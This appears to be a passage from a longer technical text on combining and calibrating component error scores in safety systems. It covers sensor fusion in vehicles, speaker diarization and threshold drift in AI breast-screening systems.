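Suppose one component of a vehicle reports that the lane ahead is clear, and another reports that the shoulder is clear, so the vehicle can swerve onto it if the lane turns out to be blocked. An accident then requires both reports to be wrong. If the components err independently, the probability of an accident is the product of their error probabilities.

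| Situation | Error probability, lane | Error probability, shoulder | True product | Product if the shoulder channel reports the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.000125 |

X is the safer situation. If the shoulder channel reports the square of its error probability, it still ranks its own reports correctly, but Y now looks safer than X. Moving the threshold corrects for miscalibration in a single channel, but here no threshold on the products accepts X and stops the vehicle in Y.

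The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and squaring the shoulder channel's score doubles its logarithm, so that channel counts twice. If both channels reported squares, the fused score would be the square of the true product and the ranking would stay the same. Multiplication therefore preserves the ranking when all channels share this kind of distortion, but components from different suppliers are unlikely to do so.

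The right formula also depends on how an accident can happen. If the vehicle has to pass through both areas, as when it pulls over, one wrong report is enough. The chance of at least one error, for independent error probabilities p and q, is

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q).

This gives 20.8% for X and 9.75% for Y, so Y is now safer. The squared values give about 5.0% for X and 5.2% for Y, which is again the wrong order.

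Engineers call this formula noisy-OR. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares it with other ways of combining two sources of failure. Taking the larger of two calibrated scores did well on some measures of ranking, but it can understate the probability that either failure occurs. In Y it would give 5%, about half the true value. Noisy-OR on calibrated scores gives the intended probability and also did well on ranking and selective prediction.

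### Adding log-likelihood ratios

If two detectors look for an obstacle in the same place, the safety logic should not multiply their error probabilities, because both scores are evidence about the same fact. It can weigh the scores using likelihood ratios, as in speaker recognition. The likelihood ratio r is how many times more probable a detector's score is with an obstacle than without one.

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). If the detectors are conditionally independent, Bayes' rule gives

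odds of an obstacle = prior odds × r₁ × r₂,

where the prior odds come from the base rate. Conditional independence means that, for anyone who already knows whether there is an obstacle, one detector's score carries no information about the other's. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds of an obstacle) = ln(prior odds) + ln r₁ + ln r₂.

A detector's calibrated probability already includes the base rate, so the safety logic has to divide the output odds by the prior odds to recover the likelihood ratio r. Suppose obstacles are present in 1% of cases, which makes the prior odds 1/99, and two detectors each output a hazard probability of 0.5. The output odds are 1, so each likelihood ratio is 99. The fused odds are 99 × 99 / 99 = 99, a probability of 0.99. The result is this high because each detector's evidence alone raises the hazard probability from 1% to 50%.

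If the second detector should have output 0.1, its likelihood ratio is only 11. The fused odds are then 11, and the probability is about 0.92. The vehicle brakes in both cases, but at lower probabilities the same kind of error can change the decision. Suppose the camera outputs a hazard probability of 10% and the lidar should output 0.2%. The fused probability is then 2.2%, above the vehicle's braking threshold of 1%. If the lidar outputs 0.04% instead, the fused probability is 0.44% and the vehicle doesn't brake.

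The sum must include the base rate only once, and that rate must be correct. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a fusion rule, based on Bayesian odds, that took its evidence from a large language model. The rule used a base rate of 89.8% from the training data, but the 200 test cases were balanced between the two outcomes, so a case with evenly balanced evidence would come out at about 90% instead of 50%. The ECE rose from 0.158 to 0.457 with Anthropic's Opus model and from 0.205 to 0.463 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the AUC hardly changed. With a plain average of the same evidence, the ECE was 0.160 and 0.125 respectively. A wrong base rate adds the same amount to every sum, so re-tuning the threshold would have corrected the decisions but not the stated probabilities.

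Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, detected pedestrians by adding log-likelihood ratios from existing camera and lidar detectors, which they did not retrain. Using 4,488 clear-weather samples from a public driving dataset, they made one smoothed histogram of the scores of detections that matched a real object and another of the scores of detections in empty areas. The ratio of the two histograms gave the likelihood ratio for each score. This method works for any score, including one that doesn't resemble a probability, but it needs labeled data for each sensor.

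Average precision, which summarizes how well a detector's scores separate real pedestrians from false alarms, was 0.59 in clear weather for the fused detector and 0.45 for the better of the two sensors alone. The comparison didn't include a fusion of uncalibrated scores, so the gain shows the value of a second sensor but not how much the calibration added.

### Calibrated scores that combine badly

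The sum can be wrong even when every component is calibrated. Suppose the second detector is an exact copy of the first, and both give a calibrated hazard probability of 0.5. The correct combined probability is still 0.5, because the copy adds no information, but the formula gives 0.99.

Even different sensors share some causes of error. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 40% of obstacles in dense fog and 0.2% otherwise, and that 2% of obstacles appear in dense fog. Each sensor then misses about 1% of obstacles overall. If their errors were independent overall, both would miss about one obstacle in 10,000. But if their errors are independent only within each weather condition, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the obstacles in fog. That is 0.32% of all obstacles, about 32 times the rate predicted by assuming overall independence.

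In this example, the errors are independent once the weather is known. Scores that distinguished fog from clear weather would therefore combine correctly, unlike scores calibrated only on average over all weather. The same loss of detail causes grouping loss in a single component, but combining components multiplies the error. A team would also have to know every cause of error that the sensors share, including dirt on the windshield or a person in an unusual posture missing from both training sets.

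Venkatachalam and colleagues tested their fusion in simulated fog at three levels of visibility.

| Visibility | Camera | Lidar | Fused with clear-weather ratios | Fused with a correction for conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 75 m | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 50 m | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 30 m | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

In the thickest fog, the lidar lost more than half of its average precision, but the fusion still weighted its scores as it had in clear weather. To correct this, Venkatachalam and colleagues used a network that reduces the image around each detection to a single number. A separate network for each sensor turns this number into a term that is added to the log-likelihood ratio. When conditions make a sensor unreliable, the term moves the likelihood ratio toward 1, which is no evidence either way. They trained the correction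 on the same three levels of simulated fog that they tested, so its value in real fog or in rain is still unknown.

Many systems average the probabilities of their components. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless all the weight is on one of them. For example, a camera and a lidar at a loading bay each raise an alarm half of the time, independently. An obstacle is present in 90% of cases when both raise an alarm, in 50% when only one does and in 10% when neither does. The calibrated probability based on the camera alone is 70% with an alarm and 30% without, and the same is true of the lidar. Their average is therefore too low when both raise an alarm (70% instead of 90%) and too high when neither does (30% instead of 10%).

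| Alarms | Average of the stated probabilities | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70% | 90% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| None | 30% | 10% |

The average is too close to the middle because each sensor has only part of the evidence.

A short calculation shows that this is unavoidable. Let p and q be two calibrated forecasts, and let m = w × p + (1 − w) × q be their average with a weight w between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For any calibrated forecast, the mean of forecast × y equals the mean of the squared forecast, since y averages p among the cases with forecast p. Therefore

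mean of m × y = w × mean of p² + (1 − w) × mean of q².

Multiplying out m² gives

mean of m² = w × mean of p² + (1 − w) × mean of q² − w × (1 − w) × mean of (p − q)².

If m were calibrated, the two left sides would be equal. The last term would then be zero, so p and q would agree in every case. At the loading bay, the two means are 0.29 and 0.27.

Ranjan and Gneiting conclude that an average needs recalibration even if its inputs are calibrated. They propose passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, an S-shaped or bowed curve with two parameters, α and β. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), which extends the method to forecasts of quantities, explains that the curve leaves the average unchanged when both parameters are 1. When both are 5, the curve turns the loading bay's 70% into 90% and its 30% into 10%. Fitting α and β requires labeled cases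 that include the scores of both sensors.

Averaging forecasts of a quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, can also overstate uncertainty. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three equally good forecasts. Averaging their probability distributions produced an expected variance of about 4.17, although the expected squared error was about 2.83. Averaging their quantiles instead gave a variance of 3.5, which was also too high.

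Averaging may still help if the components are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites Hora (2004) for theory and evidence that the average can be better calibrated than the components in this case. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the underconfidence that averaging introduces may partly cancel their error, but how much has to be measured on data.

### Voting with separate thresholds

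People who think good ranking is enough can avoid fusing the scores by giving each channel its own threshold and combining the yes-or-no results. The vehicle then brakes if either channel raises an alarm (OR voting) or only if both do (AND voting). The result depends only on each channel's ranking and threshold, so a monotone rescaling of one channel's scores has no effect if its threshold is rescaled the same way.

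Suppose two channels look for the same obstacles, and each catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear cases. If their errors are independent, OR voting catches 99% of the obstacles and brakes needlessly in 9.75% of clear cases, while AND voting catches 81% and brakes needlessly in 0.25%. If the channels always err together, both rules give the same 90% and 5% as one channel alone. Voting doesn't remove errors with shared causes, but engineers can measure their effect by counting the complete rule's results on labeled data, without assuming independence.

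Voting discards how far each score is from its threshold. Suppose obstacles are present in 0.1% of cases and two independent detectors each give a 0.9% probability of an obstacle. Neither reaches a braking threshold of 1%, so even OR voting lets the vehicle drive on. But each probability is about nine times the base rate, and adding both log-likelihood ratios to the prior log-odds gives a combined probability of 7.6%. Driving on then has 7.6 times the expected loss of braking. Lower thresholds would catch this case, but with OR voting the vehicle would also brake when one detector gave a slightly raised probability and the other gave one near zero.

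Voting with one threshold per channel cannot always separate the situations a vehicle should accept from those it should reject. In the lane-and-shoulder example, suppose the vehicle should accept exactly those situations where the chance that both reports are wrong is at most 0.22%. It should then accept X and its mirror image, with 20% for the lane and 1% for the shoulder. It should reject Y, as well as a situation Z with 1% for the lane and 90% for the shoulder, where the product is 0.9%. If the vehicle requires both channels to be below their thresholds, both thresholds must be at least 20% to let in X and its mirror image, which also lets in Y. If it requires only one channel to be below its threshold, both thresholds must be under 5% to keep out Y. X can then pass only because of its 1% for the lane, and a lane threshold that accepts X also accepts Z.

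In work on truck platooning, Groß and colleagues describe a similar loss when several uncertain quantities, each with its own limit, enter one calculation. Sometimes one value just misses its limit and the safety logic replaces it with the worst case, while another value is less uncertain than its limit allows. They suggest carrying the uncertainties through to the final result, such as the safe following distance, and applying one threshold there. This avoids the loss, but the component that calculates the distance must then combine the uncertainties correctly, which it can't do from a ranking alone.

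### A combiner fitted to joint data

The other reply is to learn how to combine the scores. A common method is logistic regression on the raw scores s₁ and s₂,

ln(odds of an obstacle) = b + w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂,

where b, w₁ and w₂ are fitted to labeled cases in which both channels gave a score. The formula has the same shape as the sum of log-likelihood ratios, but the weights can correct for both scale and dependence. If one channel reports squares and the scores enter as logarithms, its weight comes out at half of what it would have been. If the second detector is a copy of the first, the two weights together come to what one detector would get alone, so the fit doesn't count the evidence twice.

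Logistic regression still assumes that the scores enter as a weighted sum. Isotonic regression with several inputs fits an error frequency to each combination of scores and assumes only that a riskier score in any channel never lowers that frequency. Only the ranking within each channel matters, so any monotone rescaling of a channel leaves the fitted values the same. The method needs much more data, because the cases are spread over all combinations of scores.

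Such a trained combiner outputs a calibrated probability if the fit is good. The component scores therefore don't need to be calibrated, but the fused score does, unless the team has one fixed cost ratio and can tune a threshold instead.

Collecting joint data takes the most effort, because the sensors have to record the same scenes and the informative cases are those in which several channels fail at once. In the fog example, if 1% of reports concern a real obstacle, a million labeled reports contain about 100 misses by each sensor but only about 32 by both. With 10,000 reports, the engineers would probably see no joint misses and might conclude that the sensors are independent.

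The team also has to redo this work whenever a component changes. A new camera network has different scores and makes different errors, so its old weight is wrong, and the lidar's may be too. Thresholds tuned jointly for a vote have the same problem. With likelihood ratios, a supplier can recalibrate the new camera alone and leave the rest of the system unchanged, but only if the sensors stay conditionally independent. If they share causes of error, the new camera may share more or fewer of them with the lidar than the old one did, and the team needs new joint data to find out.

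### Experiments on calibrating before combining

Bella Sanjuán, Ferri Ramírez and colleagues (2012), in *On the effect of calibration in classifier combination*, studied calibration before and after combining classifiers. They found that the combined result depends on the individual models' calibration as well as their quality and diversity. A calibration method that can change the order of the cases gave better combinations than methods that can't. This fits the examples above, since a curve that only rescales one classifier's scores can correct its weight in the sum but can't improve its ranking.

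Newer evidence comes from speaker diarization, the task of working out who speaks when in a recording. In *Probabilistic Fusion and Calibration of Neural Speaker Diarization Models*, Alvarez-Trejos, Balanya and colleagues (2025) combined three neural networks of the same design, each using different features of the sound. The networks had learned only from simulated conversations. The researchers calibrated them on real calls and tested them on 148 telephone calls with two speakers each. The error rate below covers missed speech, speech reported during silence and speech credited to the wrong person.

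| How the networks combine | Error rate, raw scores | Error rate, calibrated first |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 8.43% | 7.76% |
| Average of the raw outputs | 8.25% | 7.66% |
| Average of the raw outputs, weighted by their size | 7.81% | 7.69% |
| Average of the probabilities, weighted by certainty | 8.43% | 7.76% |
| Trained combiner (logistic regression) | 7.33% | 7.23% |
| Voting on final decisions | 9.03% | 7.94% |

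Calibration helped every method, but it helped the trained combiner least, presumably because the learned weights had already put the networks on a common scale. The gain for voting may be only weak evidence against the view that good ranking is enough. A vote shouldn't need calibrated scores, but the researchers used a fixed threshold of 0.5 throughout, so calibration also changed which raw scores counted as speech. Tuning the thresholds might have brought much of the same gain.

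Calibrating on real calls also adapted the networks to real speech. After the researchers fine-tuned the networks on the same calls, calibration lowered the error of the averaged probabilities only from 7.07% to 7.03%. When they applied a less suitable calibration method to the networks without fine-tuning, each of the three got worse on its own (the best network's error rose from 10.4% to 10.9%), but the error of their average fell from 8.43% to 8.25%, which isolates the effect of a common scale.

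Fusing first and then calibrating the result usually worked better still. With fine-tuned networks, this order beat calibrating first for every method except the plain average of probabilities, and the lowest error was 6.54%, against 6.91% for voting. It also takes one calibration instead of three, but that calibration goes out of date whenever a vehicle maker changes any of the networks.

Better calibration doesn't always improve a combination. *Representation Before Weighting* (2026) describes the fusion of two pretrained models that label objects in 3D scans. Calibration cut one model's ECE from 29.2% to 1.5% and the other's from 43.3% to 0.7%. But when the models were weighted by their calibrated confidence, the fused labels scored 34.51, slightly below the 34.87 of a plain average. The paper's explanation is that fusion also depends on which classes each model can recognize and how the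 models' errors are related. Weighting an average by confidence is also a different operation from adding evidence, and good calibration doesn't guarantee that it will work well. A more elaborate weighting, which also predicted correctness from context and cut off negative values, scored only 27.80, or 33.25 without the cut-off.

An early draft of *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, claimed that recalibrating a single detector beat the whole ensemble. The comparison was unfair because only the single detector had been fitted with labels from the test collection. When the ensemble was refitted with the same labels, it classified 98.05% of the images correctly, compared with 96.60% for the single detector. Its AUC was also higher by 0.0025, but the difference in ECE was too small to separate the two. Before refitting, the ensemble had ranked the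 images worse than its best member, with an AUC of 0.9896 against 0.9961. A combiner can therefore perform worse than one of its components if it is not refitted to the data in use.

### Successive frames

Safety logic can combine successive frames from a single camera that reports several times a second, but the frames are far from independent. Suppose obstacles are present in 1% of cases and the camera outputs an obstacle probability of 0.5% in each of ten frames. Adding the log-likelihood ratios as if the frames were independent gives a probability of about one in 100,000. If the ten frames are nearly identical, the probability is still close to 0.5%, and if the camera can't recognize an obstacle, it will miss it in all ten.

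Frames from one component share the same miscalibration, which avoids some of the problems of combining separate channels. If every frame's error probability is reported at twice its true value, the products for two objects seen in the same number of frames keep their order, but with different numbers of frames they may not. Suppose errors are independent, and one object is seen in two frames with a 1% error probability each and another in three frames at 4% each. The products are 0.01% and 0.0064%, so the second object is safer. Doubling every value gives 0.04% and about 0.051%, which makes the first object appear safer.

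Groß and colleagues compared several rules for combining frames in their traffic-sign study. The network classified the sign in each of ten successive images, and one rule took a majority vote over the images so far, with ties going to the most recent candidate. Voting cut the share of misread signs from 7.89% to 5.57%, averaged over all ten positions, and to 3.69% at the tenth image. Later images are easier to classify because the sign grows larger as the car approaches, but the vote still did better than the single images from the third position on.

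Estimating how likely the vote was to be wrong was harder. An uncertainty wrapper gave an error probability for each image, and the researchers tried five ways of deriving the vote's error probability from these values. The table splits each Brier score into refinement loss and loss from miscalibration, and lower is better in every column.

| Error probability for the vote | Brier score | Refinement loss | Loss from miscalibration | Part due to overconfidence |
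|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.0487 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all values | 0.0490 | 0.0434 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Largest value | 0.0588 | 0.0488 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Smallest value | 0.0481 | 0.0466 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Wrapper fitted to whole series | 0.0356 | 0.0346 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Almost all of the product's miscalibration was overconfidence. Groß and colleagues attribute this to the dependence between frames, since rain or dirt on the lens lasts for the whole series and causes the same mistake repeatedly. The product still had a slightly better Brier score than the latest image's value, so a team that compared only Brier scores would have chosen the more dangerous rule.

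The same row also supports the ranking view. The product has a lower refinement loss than the largest or smallest value, so it separates right votes from wrong ones better. With perfect recalibration, its Brier score would fall to 0.0434, below that of every simple rule in the table. A threshold tuned on the product itself would also benefit from this better separation, as long as the engineers didn't read the product as a probability.

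Comparing the largest or smallest error probability with a braking threshold amounts to voting across frames. The largest value exceeds the threshold if any frame does, and the smallest only if every frame does. The largest value almost never understated the risk, but it overstated it so much that a vehicle would stop far too often. The smallest value tends to come from frames in which the wrapper underestimated the risk.

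The wrapper for whole series avoids a fixed rule. It adds four facts about the series to conditions such as rain and darkness:

- the share of images that agree with the current vote
- the number of images so far
- the number of different signs that the network has named
- the sum of the certainties of the images that agree with the vote.

The error counts for each group in the wrapper's decision tree then reflect the dependence between frames without a separate model of it. The share of agreeing images and the summed certainty were enough to reach the best Brier score. As with any combiner fitted to joint data, the counts apply only to the network and the series that produced them. The calibration used series of ten images, so a camera with a higher frame rate, whose successive images are more alike, would need a new calibration.

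## Reusing a threshold when base rates, equipment or models change

Engineers set thresholds and fit calibration curves using labeled data collected at particular places and times with one version of a component. A threshold of 0.9 that worked last month will work this month, at another site or with the next version only if outputs with that score are still wrong about as often. That error rate may change if hazards become rarer or more common, new equipment or surroundings change the images, or the supplier replaces the model. If only the base rate has changed, engineers can correct the scores exactly, provided the scores are probabilities.

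### Correcting for a new base rate

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) considers a classifier whose training data contain a different mix of cases from the real world. In its example, researchers recruit people for a medical study so that half of them have a disease. A model trained on this group will overstate the probability of disease in the general population.

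The correction follows from the same odds form of Bayes' rule that combined the evidence of two detectors. Suppose the base rate changes, but obstacles still look the way obstacles looked before and clear scenes still look the way clear scenes looked. Then each image keeps its likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

In terms of probabilities, with π for the old base rate, π′ for the new one and p for the stated hazard probability, the corrected probability is

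p′ = (π′ / π) × p / [(π′ / π) × p + ((1 − π′) / (1 − π)) × (1 − p)].

Suppose a detector outputs a calibrated hazard probability of 0.09 on city streets, where the base rate is 1%. The odds are 0.09 / 0.91, or about 0.099. On a rural road with a base rate of 0.1%, the prior odds drop from 1/99 to 1/999, so the same output corresponds to odds of about 0.0098, or a hazard probability of about 0.0097. With a threshold of 0.01, the vehicle should brake on the city street but not on the rural road.

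At a stated probability of 0.09, ignoring the correction makes almost no difference, because accepting the report has an expected loss of 0.97 and braking has a loss of 1. The difference is larger at lower values. A stated probability of 0.02 corrects to about 0.002 on the rural road, so a vehicle that brakes there takes a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. If the base rate rises instead, skipping the correction is dangerous. Near a school with a base rate of 0.05, a stated probability of 0.003 corrects to about 0.015, and a vehicle that skips the correction fails to brake when it should.

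The formula gives wrong answers for a score that isn't a probability. A detector that outputs the square of the hazard probability gives 0.0081 when the probability is 0.09, and the formula turns this into about 0.0008, a twelfth of the right value. Engineers who have the calibration curve can convert 0.0081 back to 0.09 before applying the formula. Without the curve, they can't tell how far to move the threshold.

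A change in the base rate does not affect the ranking, because the corrected probability rises whenever the old one does. Engineers who rely on ranking can therefore find the new threshold from their old labeled data by counting each obstacle as 0.1 of a case and each clear scene as about 1.01 cases, then choosing the threshold with the lowest cost. This applies the same correction to the counts instead of the scores, so it requires the old data.

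Some requirements still hold at the same threshold when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector catches 90% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear scenes. Under the same assumption about how obstacles and clear scenes look, neither rate depends on how common obstacles are. Selective risk, the share of accepted scenes that contain an obstacle, rises with the base rate. It is about 0.11% when the base rate is 1% and about 0.55% when it is 5%, so a limit on it may no longer be met.

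### Estimating an unknown base rate

The safety logic may not know the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the classifier's outputs on the new cases, without labels:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct every output with the formula, using the current estimate of the new base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected outputs as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

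One test of estimating the base rate in new cases used a small neural network trained on an equal mix of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new cases, the estimate averaged 14.7%. Using that estimate raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true base rate. When that class made up 90% of the new cases, the estimate was 85.6%.

Both estimates lean toward the 50% in the training data, probably because the network's probabilities were imperfect. The researchers point out that the method needs reasonably accurate probabilities, so a score that only ranks cases can't supply the estimate either. If obstacles become more common than they were in training, an estimate that leans toward the old base rate will be too low, and a vehicle that relies on it will brake too rarely.

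The formula also fails if the obstacles change. At a base rate of 1%, a hazard probability of 0.09 means that this score is about 9.8 times as common with an obstacle as without one. Suppose the obstacles on the rural road are mostly fallen branches and animals instead of parked cars, and the detector gives them this score more often, making it 30 times as common with an obstacle as without one. The true hazard probability is then about 2.9%, almost three times the braking threshold, but the formula still gives 0.97%.

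### New surroundings and new wording

A score can lose its calibration even if the error probability of each kind of report stays the same. Band A of the second camera component mixes a few night reports, which have an error probability of 6%, with many safer ones at about 0.1%. If the vehicle drives more after dark and night reports grow to a fifth of the band, the band's average error probability rises from 0.2% to about 1.3%. This is above the 1% threshold, but the component still gives the same score.

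Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate also failed on corrupted photographs, as described earlier, and a recent experiment with language models found a similar problem without any corruption. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four typed decision models on three datasets of short texts (everyday requests, banking questions and general-knowledge questions). These models choose one option from a fixed list, such as the department that should handle a customer's request. One option is a fallback for cases that none of the others covers.

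They set a threshold meant to limit unnecessary fallbacks to 5% of the cases in which a regular option was right. For each model and dataset, they subtracted the best regular option's score from the fallback's score in those cases, and set the threshold at a value that about 95% of these differences did not exceed. This controls the rate if new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

On the dataset used for tuning, the thresholds met the limit in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. When Xie and colleagues applied them to another dataset, 19 of 48 comparisons exceeded the limit, and the worst had 17.4% unnecessary fallbacks. The comparisons share test texts, so they are not independent. The limit covers unnecessary fallbacks, which correspond to the vehicle's unnecessary stops, but not the errors that a threshold lets through.

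Even the wording of the instructions affected the results. The researchers described the fallback in two logically equivalent ways, by listing the categories it covers or by excluding all the others. One model chose differently under the two descriptions for a third of the everyday requests that belonged in the fallback. With another model, a threshold tuned for one description of the banking categories exceeded the 5% limit under the other. An engineer who rewrites an instruction for clarity may not think to retune the threshold.

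The experiment is evidence against reusing a threshold without checking it. It didn't test whether recalibrated probabilities would have transferred any better.

### Breast screening on different machines

Breast screening provides detailed figures from real equipment. The AI system scores each mammogram, and the program would call the woman back for further tests if the score reached the threshold. This recall is the fallback, and the recall rate is the share of women called back. In the cases below, the AI's decisions did not affect the women's care.

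When researchers ran a commercial system on three years of images from a Scottish program, it would have recalled 47.7% of women at its preset threshold, compared with the 5.0% the program actually recalled. It still ranked the images well, with an AUC of 0.95. With a threshold tuned to the site, its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% until technicians upgraded the software on the X-ray machines. The rate then rose to between 23.8% and 38.6%, although the AI had not changed. The first human reader's monthly rate never exceeded 7.9%. The system needed a threshold of about 0.27 for images from the old software and about 0.43 for images from the new software.

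Kelly, Wilson and colleagues saw a similar shift when they ran Google's system silently alongside radiologists at 12 sites in London (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had chosen the initial thresholds using images from around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the old images.

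They raised the thresholds using recall rates alone, because it was too early to know which women had cancer. The target was an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both services, so one service still missed the target. This kind of re-tuning needs only a good ranking and a sensible target recall rate. However, cancer was more common among the women screened after the adjustment than before it, and a target based only on recall rates doesn't show when more women should be recalled.

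Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift partly to newer X-ray machines and partly to changes in the women screened and in how the radiologists read the images. In an earlier part of the study, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those screened on the older model.

A Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), compared three machines by running one commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms. The system scores images from 0 to 100. The threshold that maximized the sum of the share of cancers flagged and the share of healthy women not flagged was 23 for all the machines together, but it differed widely between them.

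| Machine | Median score | Flagged with threshold 23 | Cancers flagged with threshold 23 | Best threshold for this machine | Flagged with that threshold | Cancers flagged with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

By their counts, among images with a score of 23 or more, about 2.4% of those from the Siemens machine were of women who had cancer, compared with about 8% of those from the Philips machine. A calibration curve fitted to one machine's scores would be badly wrong for the other's.

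Separate thresholds cut the overall share of images flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% without flagging fewer cancers. But the AI still missed eight of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine, and the researchers suggest that a program might have to stop using the AI on some machines. The Philips result is based on few cancers. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same images they tested them on, so results on new images would probably be somewhat worse.

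Such differences between machines are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found a range of image-processing versions and settings across 498 machines, most of them in the UK's screening program, and some of these changed over time. The audit did not measure how the differences affect any AI system. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of published studies, reports that recall rates fell by 20% in a Danish program that used AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It concludes that whether recall rises or falls seems to depend on the threshold and on how the program settles disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

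### A new version of the model

When a supplier updates a component, the same input can get a different score. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the commercial system Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The AUC for cancers found at screening rose from 0.949 with version 1.7 to 0.976 with version 2.1.

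The system gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. The table combines cancers found at screening with interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings.

| Score | Cancers with version 1.7 | Share | Cancers with version 2.1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 14,347 | 0.10% | 2 of 10,563 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1 of 5,930 | 0.02% | 15 of 10,684 | 0.14% |
| 9 | 80 of 13,334 | 0.60% | 55 of 11,546 | 0.48% |
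| 10 | 732 of 11,963 | 6.1% | 778 of 12,605 | 6.2% |

A score of 10 meant almost the same in both versions, so a program that sends only examinations scored 10 to extra readers could keep its rule. Among examinations scored 2, the cancer rate was about eight times as high after the update, although this estimate is based on only 16 cancers. A program that skipped human reading for scores of 1 and 2 would have missed 15 cancers in 20,277 examinations with the old version and 17 in 21,247 with the new one.

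An update can also change individual decisions while barely changing the total. Among the 200 interval cancers, 90 scored 10 with the old version and 89 with the new one. But 23 had risen to 10 and 24 had fallen below it, so the decision changed for almost a quarter of the 200.

An old threshold can fail even when a new model ranks reports better. Suppose a supplier improves the second camera component, but the new version outputs half the old error probability for every report in band B. Those reports now get a probability of 0.002, below the tuned threshold of 0.004, so the vehicle accepts them again. Recalibrating each version before release would prevent this.

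### Whether calibration transfers better

People who think ranking is enough can reply that calibration also gets worse when conditions change. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) summarizes earlier experiments in which models that were well calibrated on familiar data became considerably miscalibrated on data from elsewhere. The Swiss figures are recent evidence of the same problem, because no single calibration curve can fit scores whose meaning differs threefold between machines. The speaker verifier that failed on very clean recordings is another example. Calibrated scores have a clear advantage when only the base rate changes, but new equipment can make both the probabilities and a tuned threshold wrong.

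Fisch and colleagues train a second model to estimate when the first model's probabilities will be inaccurate, and the system withholds those probabilities. To prepare the second model for unfamiliar data, they train it on images altered in many ways. Across several tasks, including predicting lung cancer risk, this reduced one summary measure of calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with simpler ways of choosing which cases to withhold. They say the method isn't guaranteed to work on new kinds of change.

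When both the threshold and the probabilities are wrong, they take different numbers of labels to repair. Suppose the second camera component moves to a new city and its bands keep the same error frequencies. With 4,000 labeled reports, about 1,000 fall in band B, and about 20 of those are wrong. Nine or fewer errors would put the estimated error rate below the street threshold of 1%, but the chance of that is only about one in 200. So 4,000 labels are enough to set that threshold.

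To estimate the whole calibration curve to within about a fifth of its value, the engineers need about 25 errors in each band. Band A has an error rate of only 0.2%, so they need about 12,500 reports from that band, or about 21,000 in all. That is about five times as many labels as the single threshold needs, and most of the extra labels go to the safest reports, where errors are rarest.

The advantage shrinks if the vehicle needs several thresholds. On the highway, where the threshold is 10%, engineers using the same 4,000 reports would wrongly place band C above it about one time in twelve, because the band's true error frequency is 8%, close to the threshold. If they have good reason to believe that only the base rate has changed, they can recalibrate every score with one new number, and the recalibrated scores work for all cost ratios.

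Re-tuning even one threshold takes a lot of data. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the AI developer used 10,000 cases from each screening center to choose the local threshold, and said it would do the same before clinical use at any new center. At the cancer rate that Kelly and colleagues found in British programs, 10,000 cases include about 75 cancers found at screening. It also takes up to three years to learn about the cancers that everyone missed, because British women are screened every three years.

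### Monitoring scores and counting errors

Any score lets engineers monitor a component without labels. They can record the distribution of scores or the share of outputs that go to the fallback, and investigate if either changes. This would have revealed the jump in recall rates in Scotland within a month.

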